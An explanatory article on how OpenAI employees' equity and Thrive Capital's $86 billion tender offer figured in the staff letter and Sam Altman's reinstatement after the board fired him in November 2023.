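# Employee equity and the tender offer in the reversal of Sam Altman's firing at OpenAI, November 2023

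## OpenAI's structure in 2023 and the five days of the firing

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, the chatbot whose release in November 2022 set off a rush of investment in artificial intelligence. In 2023 it had an unusual structure. A charity controlled the company, and the charity's board owed its duty to a mission rather than to the investors and employees who stood to profit. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

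Between Altman's firing and his return, nearly the whole staff signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them were about to sell part of their equity in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and people have argued ever since about how much the money affected the outcome. Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, wrote to California's attorney general that the employees "assuredly appreciated Altman's leadership" but also had a material interest in a sale that his departure had put at risk. Both motives are plausible, but they are hard to separate because either one gave an employee reason to sign.

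### How a charity came to control a business

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than leave it to Google, which had bought the leading laboratory, DeepMind. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI (2025) told the same attorney general that the founders had believed a public charity would be the most effective vehicle for the mission.

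Rewarding staff was part of the idea for OpenAI from the beginning. *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, reproduces a 2015 message in which Altman proposed the project. He wrote that the technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, while the people working on it would "get startup-like compensation if it works". A charity has no shares to give its staff, so OpenAI did not offer that compensation in its first few years. It relied on donations, which came to $130.5 million according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025). By 2019 its leaders had decided that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted. Altman later said they needed "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much".

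Their answer was the "capped-profit" company. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, which took over most of the staff, then around 100 people. The charity was the general partner, which runs the partnership, and investors and employees were limited partners, who have a financial stake in it. OpenAI said it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers, and attracting and keeping talented people, and that it knew of no legal form that would let it raise such sums while still serving the mission.

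Under the cap, each limited partner agreed in advance to a maximum return, and anything the company earned for them beyond it would go to the charity. For the first round of investors, the maximum was 100 times the investment. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, although The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the cap rise. The cap was meant to prevent most of the wealth from going to a few shareholders if AGI produced an enormous amount of it. However, a cap of 100 times is so high that it does little to weaken an investor's interest in a rising price. Until the company comes near the cap, the investor gains from a higher price much as an ordinary shareholder would.

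OpenAI's paperwork for investors and employees opened with a warning in a large purple box. Everyone who joined signed an agreement that the company's obligation to its Charter (its published statement of principles) came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The operating agreement in force by 2023, which Public Citizen quotes, also put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The employees of November 2023 had therefore accepted in writing that they might lose their equity because of a decision made for the mission.

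By 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit wholly owned a manager entity, OpenAI GP LLC, which had the power to govern the business. Employees and outside investors owned a holding company, which held most of the operating business, OpenAI Global, LLC. Microsoft, which had committed billions of dollars, had a minority stake and no seat on the board. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), the legal scholar Gad Weiss treats OpenAI as one of the most prominent early cases of "aligned structuring". Weiss lists the main parts of this design as a nonprofit parent with undisputed control, caps on returns and a legal duty on managers to put safety before profit. OpenAI has since given up this design and, according to its *Our structure* page, moved all its equity holders to conventional stock in October 2025.

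OpenAI employees held profit participation units, or PPUs, in place of ordinary shares. A PPU was a right to a share of the company's future profits. Vesting is the schedule by which an employee gains full title to equity the company has granted. A tender offer is an organised sale in which investors, or the company itself, buy shares or similar rights from existing holders at a set price. Because OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, a tender offer was the obvious way for staff to turn their units into cash, and in November 2023 the investment firm Thrive Capital was leading one.

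### The rule on directors' stakes

The charity's control would have meant little if its directors had owned large stakes in the business, so OpenAI adopted two rules in 2019. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission, expressly including decisions about payouts to investors and employees.

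OpenAI's own documents did not bar all board members from holding equity, although Fortune (2023) reported in the week of the crisis that nobody on the board could hold a financial interest in the company. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, told senators that the board "remains majority independent" and that independent directors held no equity. OpenAI (2023) made the same two points when it announced his dismissal six months later. Both statements allow for a minority of insiders with equity. Neither repeats the 2019 voting restriction, so it is hard to be sure from these documents how OpenAI understood that restriction by the time of the firing.

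Altman reportedly held almost no equity in OpenAI, which is unusual for the head of a startup. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, he said his only stake was an "immaterial" fraction through Y Combinator, the startup accelerator he used to run. Fortune (2023) reported that he had at first held back from taking equity to keep a majority of the board independent. He joked about taking a single share so that he would never have to answer the question again. A company spokesman later told Fortune (2024) that Altman held no PPUs either. His Y Combinator interest was through a venture fund, and Fortune (2025) put it at less than a fraction of a percent.

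Many of the employees who fought for Altman's return had a large financial stake in OpenAI's valuation, while Altman had almost none, at least through OpenAI equity. He may have had plenty of other reasons to want the job back, but the argument about money in this episode mostly concerns the staff and the investors.

### The six directors and their stated reason

The board shrank to six members in 2023 after three directors left: Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist; Shivon Zilis, an investment executive; and Will Hurd, a former congressman.

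| Director | Position in November 2023 | Equity in OpenAI | Voted to remove Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | None directly | No |
| Greg Brockman | Chairman of the board and president of the company | Yes | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Yes | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Independent; chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | None | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Independent; technology entrepreneur | None | Yes |
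| Helen Toner | Independent; Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | None | Yes |

The entries for the three independent directors come from OpenAI's own announcement. Those for Brockman and Sutskever are less well documented for 2023. Celebrity Net Worth, a website that estimates fortunes, credits each of them with around $30 billion of OpenAI equity in 2026. The amount deserves caution, but equity held by two founding employees is consistent with everything OpenAI had said about its rules. The 2019 limit allowed only a minority of the board to hold stakes, so two of the six directors was the maximum. If Altman had also taken a stake, half the board would have had one.

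The charity's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any of their colleagues without warning, and without a formal meeting if they consented in writing. The board had six directors, so a majority was four. The three independent directors needed one more vote, and it came from Sutskever, who held equity himself and so had something to lose financially from the firing.

Sutskever may not have been eligible to vote. If firing the chief executive during an employee share sale counted as a decision on which the limited partners' interests and the mission might conflict, the 2019 restriction would have barred both him and Brockman from voting. That would have left four directors without direct stakes, including Altman. Three of the four wanted Altman removed, so a simple majority would still have favored firing him.

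Altman himself had cited this power as a reason to trust OpenAI. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023. *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) presents this remark alongside the events of November.

The directors wrote that, after a deliberative review, they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board in doing its job. They gave no examples, so employees, investors and reporters were left to guess what they meant. An internal memo soon afterwards ruled out malfeasance but did not explain the accusation.

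It later emerged that before the firing, Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of internal messages and other documents at the board's request, alleging that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors, particularly on safety. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board about the release of ChatGPT or his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which raised $175 million to invest in young AI companies. (OpenAI says that he would receive no financial benefit from the fund.) She also said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. AIChief reports that Toner and McCauley have since testified that Altman misled them. Altman has said he doubts that this was the full reason for his firing. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal".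 It released no written report, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

The signatories of the employee letter could have known little of this, and that matters most in judging the letter. The dossier and Toner's account were not public in November 2023, so most staff had to weigh a one-sentence accusation against a chief executive they knew and a company that seemed to be collapsing.

### The five days

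At about noon in California on Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Altman over a video call with a few minutes' notice, and announced it shortly afterwards. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He had not known about the meeting beforehand, according to Fortune (2023), and he resigned within hours. Three senior researchers also quit. Microsoft had received little notice, and an investor told Fortune that investors had not heard in advance.

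On Saturday 18 November, Microsoft, Thrive Capital and other investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but a deadline passed without a deal.

On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, mediated. Murati wanted to rehire both men. The talks failed, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Dozens of employees announced that they were resigning.

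On Monday 20 November, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. OpenAI's staff published the employee letter the same day, threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. Fortune counted more than 700 signatures from a workforce of roughly 750, and the later tally was 745 out of 770. Sutskever also signed and apologised publicly for his part in the firing, which left three board members who still supported the firing.

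Late in the evening of Tuesday 21 November in California, already Wednesday on the east coast, the two sides reached an agreement. Altman returned as chief executive. Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman of a new initial board, alongside the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, the only previous director to keep a seat. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back. Altman accepted an internal investigation and rejoined the board in March 2024, after it ended. Microsoft obtained a non-voting observer's seat by the end of November. Thrive's purchase of employee equity also went ahead.

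## What employees held and what the tender offer would have paid

Vox reported in 2024 that OpenAI employees often got most of their expected compensation as equity, so the price of a PPU could matter more to them than their salary. In November 2023 investors were about to buy PPUs at roughly three times the price they had paid that spring.

### How a PPU worked

Most startups give their staff shares, or options to buy shares later at a fixed low price. OpenAI offered neither traditional equity nor options because of its capped-profit structure, as Fortune (2023) noted. Employees with options have to pay to exercise them before they have any shares to sell. PPUs had the advantage of needing no exercise, according to Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a wealth manager's guide, and sellers typically owe capital gains tax on their profit.

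An employee first received a grant of units, which carried a right to OpenAI's later profits. In CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024), former staff recalled that at each grant they had to send the US tax authority a document giving the units' fair market value as $0. US tax law often values such rights at what they would pay if the company closed on the day of the grant, which in this case would have been nothing.

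The units then vested on a schedule set out in the employee's contract. Staff tended to assume that vested units were theirs for good, like salary already paid.

Employees could not necessarily sell their vested units. Fortune (2024) reported that sellers in a sale at the end of 2024 had to have received their equity more than two years earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 sale required two years of service at the company. It is unclear whether OpenAI applied a two-year rule in 2023, when many of its staff were new. The Information put the workforce at 400 when the previous tender offer ended in spring 2023. By the time of the employee letter, it was 770. At least about 370 people had therefore been at OpenAI for well under a year, and none of them could have sold anything under a two-year rule.

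The profit cap did not directly limit the price at which an employee could resell a unit, but if the buyer took over the same capped right, no sensible buyer would pay more than the capped profits were worth. The first investors' cap was 100 times their investment, but the multiple for employees' units is unclear. Investors willing to pay three times the spring price presumably thought the cap was too far off to matter much.

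Staff could sell their equity only when OpenAI arranged a sale. The company had no plans to go public and was too expensive for another company to buy, so CNBC concluded that these sales were the only way for holders to get cash in the near term. Startups run such sales partly because the prospect of cash helps them keep staff without going public.

By June 2024 OpenAI had held three tender offers: one in mid-2021, one between April and June 2023, and the one that was open when the board fired Altman. It told employees that it would try to hold one roughly every year, depending on how the company and the market were doing, but almost two years had passed between the first and the second. An employee who lost the chance to sell in November 2023 would not have known when the next offer would come or whether its price would be nearly as good.

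### OpenAI's power over who could sell

The incorporation documents of the holding company that handled OpenAI's employee equity gave OpenAI absolute discretion over which employees could take part in a tender offer, according to Vox, which obtained them. Altman signed the documents on 10 April 2023.

OpenAI also had a say in who could buy. An internal document that CNBC obtained describes the buyers in one type of sale as OpenAI or "pre-approved investors". In a message disclosed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Brockman planned to ask the businessman Patrick Collison to join a tender offer on condition that he did not invest in competitors. The message appears without a date in TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) and may concern an earlier sale, but it suggests that OpenAI's leaders could be selective about who bought employees' shares.

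In at least two tender offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million of equity and former employees up to $2 million. OpenAI had held only three tender offers, two of them in 2023, so at least one of the 2023 offers must have had these limits. Former employees also usually sold months after current ones. OpenAI dealt separately with people who had gone to competitors, because the law required it to give everyone in the same tender offer the same information. It did not want rivals to see its finances or the state of its negotiations with Microsoft.

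Leaving carried other risks. Under the incorporation documents, a former employee who did not sign a general release (a waiver of legal claims) within 60 days would lose vested units. OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". Another clause let it buy out former employees at fair market value at any time, which worried people who had told the tax authority that their units were worth $0. OpenAI says it has never cancelled anyone's vested equity or forced a repurchase at $0, and has offered all eligible current and former employees the same price. After a dispute over its exit agreements in 2024, it gave all sellers the same sales limit and promised not to enforce the buyout clause, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported.

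These terms made it expensive for employees to carry out their letter's threat to resign, unless a new employer made up the difference. Under the limits that CNBC described, an employee with $8 million of vested units could have sold all of them in one tender offer by staying, but only $2 million worth after leaving for Microsoft, and probably some months later. If OpenAI had classed Microsoft as a competitor, the employee might have been excluded from the official tender offer altogether.

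The signatories may not have had all this in mind. Some employees were shocked to learn of the harshest terms in May 2024, six months after the letter. The sales limits were probably better known, at least among people who had sold before.

### The terms of the 2023 sale

In October 2023 The Information reported that Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of at least $80 billion, more than 60 times OpenAI's annualised revenue. At that multiple, buyers are paying almost entirely for expected growth, so sudden doubt about who will run the company can lower the price a lot.

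The Information gave the fullest account of the terms just after Altman's return. A group of investors led by Thrive would buy up to $1 billion of stock, "and conceivably more", from employees or other investors. The deal was to close in December. Sound Ventures, actor Ashton Kutcher's investment firm, had committed about $100 million before the firing, but The Information could not determine whether it still planned to take part.

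Employees were partway through the tender offer when the board dismissed Altman. It was due to end at the beginning of December, and the buyers had not yet wired any money, according to Fortune (2023). Fortune wrote that week that the deal was "as good as dead without Altman back at OpenAI". This was a reasonable forecast, and Thrive did suspend the purchase during the crisis.

None of the $1 billion was going to OpenAI. In an ordinary funding round, a company issues new shares and keeps the proceeds. HRKatha's *No change in OpenAI’s tender offer plan for employees* (2023) explained that in this deal investors would buy existing units and the sellers would keep the money. If the sale had collapsed, OpenAI would have had the same amount in the bank. The immediate loss would have fallen personally on its employees and any investors who wanted to sell, though employees could also have worried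 about the company's future for unselfish reasons.

### Why the reported prices differ

Journalists have put the valuation at both $80 billion and $86 billion. The figures are compatible because $80 billion was a minimum, both in The Information's October 2023 report and in the New York Times's February 2024 report of "$80 billion or more" (cited in Cyprus Mail, 2024, via Reuters). In September 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported talks at between $80 billion and $90 billion, and by October Bloomberg's sources were giving $86 billion (Tan, Ludlow and Miller, 2023). The $86 billion figure is the better one to use because Bloomberg reported it both before the crisis and after the sale was complete.

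Reported valuations for the sale earlier in 2023 vary similarly. The Information put the figure at $27 billion, HRKatha at about $28 billion, and Reuters and Fortune (2023) at around $29 billion. The buyers were Thrive, Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and K2 Global. Thrive invested nearly $130 million at the $29 billion valuation, according to *How Joshua Kushner created a VC powerhouse with Thrive Capital* (Beltran, 2023).

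All these figures are valuations of the whole company, calculated from the sale of a small part. At a valuation of $86 billion, $1 billion buys about 1.2 percent. Nobody was offering to buy the rest on the same terms, and Fortune called such valuations "just paper money". The tender offer, though, would have let employees sell shares at that price.

### What the price meant for one employee

If the number of units stays the same, the value of a holding rises in proportion to the valuation. Suppose an employee's vested units were worth $1 million when Thrive invested at $29 billion. At $86 billion they would be worth:

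$1 million × (86 ÷ 29) = $2.97 million

The employee would have gained $1.97 million on paper in a little over half a year, before tax and any effect of the profit cap. Using the other reported valuations, the stake would have been worth between $2.76 million (from $29 billion to $80 billion) and $3.19 million (from $27 billion to $86 billion). The true figure was probably somewhat lower, because OpenAI hired hundreds of people between the two sales, and if it issued them new units, each existing unit became a smaller share of the company.

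The limits on sales affect larger holdings. The table shows how the limits CNBC described would apply to three hypothetical employees whose units are all vested and eligible.

| Value at $29 billion | Value at $86 billion | Most a current employee could sell | Most a former employee could sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $593,000 | $593,000 | $593,000 |
| $1 million | $2.97 million | $2.97 million | $2 million |
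| $5 million | $14.83 million | $10 million | $2 million |

The second employee's loss from Altman's firing would have depended on what happened next. If the tender offer had failed and the units had returned to their spring price, the employee would have had a paper loss of $1.97 million. If OpenAI had collapsed, the loss would have been the full $2.97 million. During the crisis, SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry, called the PPUs "now worthless". It also expected Microsoft to compensate important recruits with Microsoft equity that would vest over several years, so an employee who had been weeks away from receiving cash would have had to start waiting again.

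### Dividing the money among the staff

Dividing $1 billion by 770 employees gives about $1.3 million each. This average gives a sense of scale but is a poor guide to what any one person would have received.

Some of the $1 billion could have gone to other sellers, including investors and former staff, which would lower the average for people employed at OpenAI in November 2023. But many of those employees probably had few or no vested units, which would raise the average for the rest. The sale at the end of 2024 was capped at $1.6 billion, and Fortune expected about 400 current and former employees to share in it, an average of $4 million each. If 400 people had shared $1 billion in 2023, they would have received an average of $2.5 million each.

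Holdings were also very unequal. SemiAnalysis estimated that the units of "key employees" would be worth $10 million or more. At the top, the chief scientist's vested equity was worth $4 billion, according to *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup* (Hemmadi, 2026). That figure comes from November 2023 text messages between Altman, Nadella and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, which the parties disclosed in Musk's lawsuit.

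The same messages include a much larger total than the tender offer. Microsoft was preparing to hire OpenAI's staff, and Lightcap estimated that paying them for the equity they would leave behind would cost $25 billion without Sutskever and $29 billion with Sutskever's vested units, according to Siegler, in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*. Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft had expected to spend nearly $25 billion on bringing over Altman and his colleagues, as The American Bazaar reported.

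Lightcap's $29 billion estimate probably matches the $29 billion valuation from earlier in the year by coincidence, though Siegler connects the two. At that valuation, employees would have owned the whole company, leaving nothing for Microsoft, Thrive or anyone else. At $86 billion, the employees' share comes to about 34 percent, which is far more plausible. It is less clear how many of the units in Lightcap's estimate had vested.

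If Lightcap was roughly right, the tender offer would have bought only about 4 percent of the equity held by employees other than Sutskever, even if all the money had gone to them. Most of the staff's wealth was in units outside the offer, and its value depended on whether OpenAI survived as a leading company. Explaining the employee letter by the tender offer alone therefore leaves out most of the money. An employee could have cared very little about the December closing and still have had millions of dollars that depended on OpenAI's future.

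The sale would have mattered most in practice to employees with mid-sized stakes. Someone with $3 million of vested units might have been able to sell them all, enough to buy a house in San Francisco or to stop depending on one risky company. Sutskever, under the $10 million limit, could have sold a quarter of one percent of his vested stake. New recruits may have had nothing to sell. The offer could also have been oversubscribed, since 100 people selling $10 million each would have used up the whole $1 billion.

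### How the sale ended

The tender offer resumed as soon as Altman returned. On 1 December OpenAI confirmed that it would go ahead and extended the deadline by a month, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tender for Employee Shares Is On and Extended to Jan. 5* (2023). Employees, including those who had signed the November letter, now had until 5 January to decide whether to sell their units or keep them.

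The sale was complete by mid-February 2024, about two months late, at the original valuation of $86 billion. OpenAI and Thrive declined to comment for Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). The internal document that CNBC saw lists the whole round as running from November 2023 to March 2024, perhaps because former employees sold after current ones. There seem to be no public figures for how many people sold, how much they received, or how the total was split between staff and investors.

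The buyers kept the $86 billion valuation once Altman was back in charge, so they evidently did not think that five days of chaos had done lasting harm. The unchanged price does not measure what he was worth to the employees, because nobody ever named a price for OpenAI under Shear or Murati. It might have been zero, as SemiAnalysis assumed, or the investors might have returned after a few months with a lower offer. Employees could only guess how much they would lose without Altman when they signed the letter, and the amount is still unknown.

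The contracts and prices show that many employees had a strong financial motive to want Altman back. It is hard to tell whether that motive led them to sign the letter, because 745 of 770 employees signed, which leaves almost no difference in signing rates between people with large vested holdings and people with none. Even if all 25 employees who didn't sign had joined after the spring, about 345 others who joined in that period must have signed, and many of them probably could not have sold any units in December. Cash from the tender offer is a weak explanation for their signatures. They may have cared about the future value of their unvested units, or they may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, anger at the board or reluctance to be the one who refused.

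## What the order of events shows

The tender offer can help explain the employee letter only if staff knew the sale was in danger before they signed. They very probably did, because the press was reporting doubts about the sale by Saturday 18 November 2023, the day after the board fired Altman, and the letter came out on Monday.

### The sale over the first weekend

Thrive Capital reacted within hours. "We just immediately went to war," its founder, Joshua Kushner, later said. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that the firm put its planned investment on hold and suggested that it would complete the deal, and so pay the employees, only if Altman returned.

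Beltran gives a gentler account. Lightcap, the chief operating officer, made his first call that Friday to Kushner. He expected a panicked investor, but Kushner asked how he was and how he could help, and the two men spoke around the clock for the next five days. Both accounts could be true, since Kushner could have been kind on the phone and still refused to send the money. Thrive also had an ordinary commercial reason to pause, because it had agreed a price for a company run by Altman and Brockman, and both men had left. But tying the money to Altman's return went further, because it gave every employee with units to sell a reason to want him back.

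By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or that they expected a lower price if it did. That night The Information updated its story to say that the tender offer "appeared safe" because OpenAI staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. The directors who had fired Altman were still in charge and had not reinstated anyone. The prospect of his return alone had improved the outlook for the sale, and anyone at OpenAI who followed the news could see the connection.

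The hopes of Saturday night lasted about a day, until the directors replaced Murati with Shear. He won them over because he had recognised the dangers of AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. This made him a natural choice for a board that put its mission first, but his appointment did not help the share sale.

On Monday the South China Morning Post reported that Thrive was still "pressing ahead" with the purchase, but Thrive was assuming that it could lure Altman back. All the accounts of Thrive's position from Friday to Monday, including the reports of a suspension, therefore imply that employees would probably not get paid without Altman.

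### What the letter asked for

Some employees stayed up all Sunday night debating what to do, according to Wired's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. Their letter demanded that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstate Altman and Brockman, and that every current director then resign. Otherwise the signatories would "imminently" move to Microsoft.

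The employees' reasons were nearly all about the board's conduct. They wrote that the way the board had fired Altman and demoted Brockman had put their work at risk, and that it had never properly explained why it did so. In the passages that Money Central reprinted, they also complained that the directors had replaced Murati within two days "against the best interests of the company". They said they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees".

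The board had told OpenAI's leadership team that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", and the employees cited this as evidence that the directors were unfit. But the employees had all accepted in writing that the Charter came before their own stakes, and a director could have held the view in good faith. The employees may have been thinking of their equity when they objected, and they may also have sincerely believed that OpenAI could do nothing for its mission if it ceased to exist.

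The letter does not mention equity, the tender offer or the valuation. The closest it comes is the phrase about care for employees. This omission is weak evidence either way. People who signed to protect their money had good reason to leave it out, because a letter about payouts would have embarrassed them and helped the board, while those who signed for other reasons had no need to bring it up.

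The signatories said that they "may choose to resign", a softer threat than most headlines suggested. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* quotes the same wording from its own copy of the letter. Signing did not commit anyone to leave on a particular day. Employees gave up less by signing than they would have by resigning, so a signature is weaker evidence of a person's motives than a resignation would have been.

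It is also unclear who wrote the letter. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, wrote on the Monday morning that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped draft it. Business Insider later reported that the drafters were longtime employees with a lot of equity. Both accounts could be right. If an investor did help, the staff revolt and the investors' campaign were partly the same effort. But Shontell's claim is weak evidence, because she gave it only half a sentence and did not name the firm.

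### How many people signed, and how quickly

Reported signature counts range from 490 to 747, mostly because people were still signing as journalists reported the count. Wired's first version, quoted in Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns*, had 490 names. The journalist Kara Swisher soon reported 505. *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (Zahn, 2023) put the number at nearly 600. By Monday afternoon it was over 700, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023).

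The last counts differ by only a few names. Evan Morikawa, an engineering manager at OpenAI, gave a count of 743 out of 770, The Financial Gazette reported. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times story republished by The Irish Times, gave 747 by the end of Monday. These counts and the figure of 745 all come to about 97 percent of the staff, leaving between 23 and 27 people who did not sign. Some early reports overstated the share at that point by using a workforce of 700.

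The speed of the signing is more informative than the exact total. The letter refers to the "newly announced" Microsoft subsidiary, so its final text must have been written after Microsoft's announcement at around midnight in California. Shontell's article, time-stamped 8:39 a.m. California time, reports more than 500 signatures. About two thirds of the staff had therefore signed overnight, in under nine hours, unless some of them had signed an earlier draft.

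More than 200 others signed over the rest of Monday. They could see that most of their colleagues had already signed, including Murati and Sutskever. Farrow and Marantz report that some people who hesitated received imploring calls and messages, which is good evidence of peer pressure. The rise from 500 to 700 signatures is not good evidence of it, since many of the later signatories may have been asleep when the letter began to circulate. Peer pressure also explains the last hundred signatures better than the first hundred, when few colleagues had yet signed.

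### What Microsoft offered

Microsoft began preparing to take in OpenAI's staff two days before the employees' letter. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman to ask for a call and added, "I have one idea." By 8:25 that evening, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had the papers ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which the company could register as soon as the state office opened on Monday. GeekWire found these messages among more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. Musk's side selected the exhibits to support its case, so they may give a one-sided picture of Microsoft's motives, but the times on the messages are hard to dispute.

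Employees were talking about leaving before they had Microsoft's offer, so the offer did not create the wish to leave, though it made leaving much easier. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. Nadella testified in May 2026 that the reason for the plan was that he did not want Altman and Brockman to start a separate company, or recruiters to hire away the staff (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

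Microsoft's promise to employees grew over two days. By Monday, according to the letter, Microsoft had assured them that there were "positions for all OpenAI employees". On Tuesday, after almost everyone had signed the letter, Scott posted publicly that each of them had a role at Microsoft that "matches your compensation", as The Hill reported in *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign*.

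Some signatories may have heard about matched pay earlier. Best of AI, summarising Business Insider, says Microsoft had agreed verbally to match compensation and that some employees doubted it would happen. The summary gives no date for the agreement.

Scott also did not say what "compensation" included. Best of AI gives a typical package at OpenAI as a starting salary of $300,000 plus equity worth $2 million over four years, or $500,000 a year. Matching the salary alone would have replaced less than half of the package. Even an offer to match all of it would not have settled what happened to units that had already vested.

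#### What it would have cost

Nadella put the rough cost of hiring OpenAI's staff at $25 billion, nearly twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested in the company. That averages about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, although their holdings were very unequal.

Accounts differ on who produced the estimate. The American Bazaar attributes it to Microsoft, Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) attributes it to one of OpenAI's co-founders, and Siegler attributes it to Lightcap, who was not a founder. Several people probably repeated the same estimate.

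The more important disagreement is over what the money would have paid for. GeekWire describes it as enough to match employees' pay and their unvested equity. But Lightcap reached his higher figure by adding Sutskever's vested units, which suggests that the lower one already included other people's vested units. If so, Microsoft was considering replacing nearly everything that staff would have lost. It is unclear how quickly Microsoft would have paid, or whether in cash or its own stock. There seems to be no public evidence that employees had a binding promise, or that most of them knew about the $25 billion when they signed.

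#### How the offer changed the threat

A mass resignation is hard to organise because each person has to believe that enough others will leave and that there will be work for all of them afterwards. Microsoft removed much of this difficulty by offering everyone a job under Altman, at a company that already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computing power to continue the work.

The former director Helen Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats that they would leave en masse". She said it also gave Altman more leverage and changed the board's view of how best to pursue the mission. If the board had refused to reinstate Altman and the staff had left, the charity would have controlled an almost empty company while its former employees built the same technology at Microsoft, which answered to its shareholders. Firing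 Altman would then have weakened the charity's influence over AI.

Even so, on Monday night, with 747 names on the letter, the directors were still prepared to test whether employees would really quit, according to The Irish Times. They had some reason to doubt the threat. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* relays accounts from staff who saw Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic and did not want to work there. A threat can still succeed when the people making it would rather not carry it out, as long as the other side cannot be sure they won't.

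Other companies besides Microsoft also made offers. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, promised to match the full cash and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Mustafa Suleyman invited OpenAI's staff to join his startup, Inflection. Researchers in particular had little reason to fear unemployment.

This weakens the claim that employees were only protecting the tender offer. Moving to Microsoft would have ended the sale, and anyone who trusted Microsoft to replace their equity did not need Thrive's money. It weakens a broader financial explanation much less. If the board gave way, the sale could go ahead, and if it refused, employees could take jobs at Microsoft with some hope of matched pay. The worst financial outcome was to stay at OpenAI while everyone else left. An employee who cared only about money could therefore easily have signed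 the letter, even without much faith in Microsoft.

### Pressure from the investors

Investors also had a lot to lose, and they applied several kinds of pressure during the five days. Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, said on Sunday night that he was willing to fund a new company led by Altman and Brockman. Microsoft's decision to hire the two men ended that possibility, as Shontell pointed out, and left the venture capital firms with stakes in a company they no longer had confidence in. By Monday afternoon Khosla was calling on Shear to quit.

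That day other investors were exploring legal action, and one told the Financial Times that it "could come as soon as tomorrow". Some also considered writing down their holdings in OpenAI to zero. A write-down would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise more money, though it would not have taken any out of the company. The South China Morning Post described the idea as apparently designed to push the board into resigning.

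Investors also had sales at stake. OpenAI had planned a second tender offer for early 2024 so that early investors could sell some of their shares. In the week before the firing, sellers were also offering private blocks of shares at prices that valued the company at more than $100 billion. Those sales stopped the day Altman was fired, leaving hundreds of millions of dollars of deals unfinished. The employees' tender offer was one of several transactions that depended on confidence in OpenAI's leadership, and investors would have had reason to press for Altman's return even if staff had not been selling anything.

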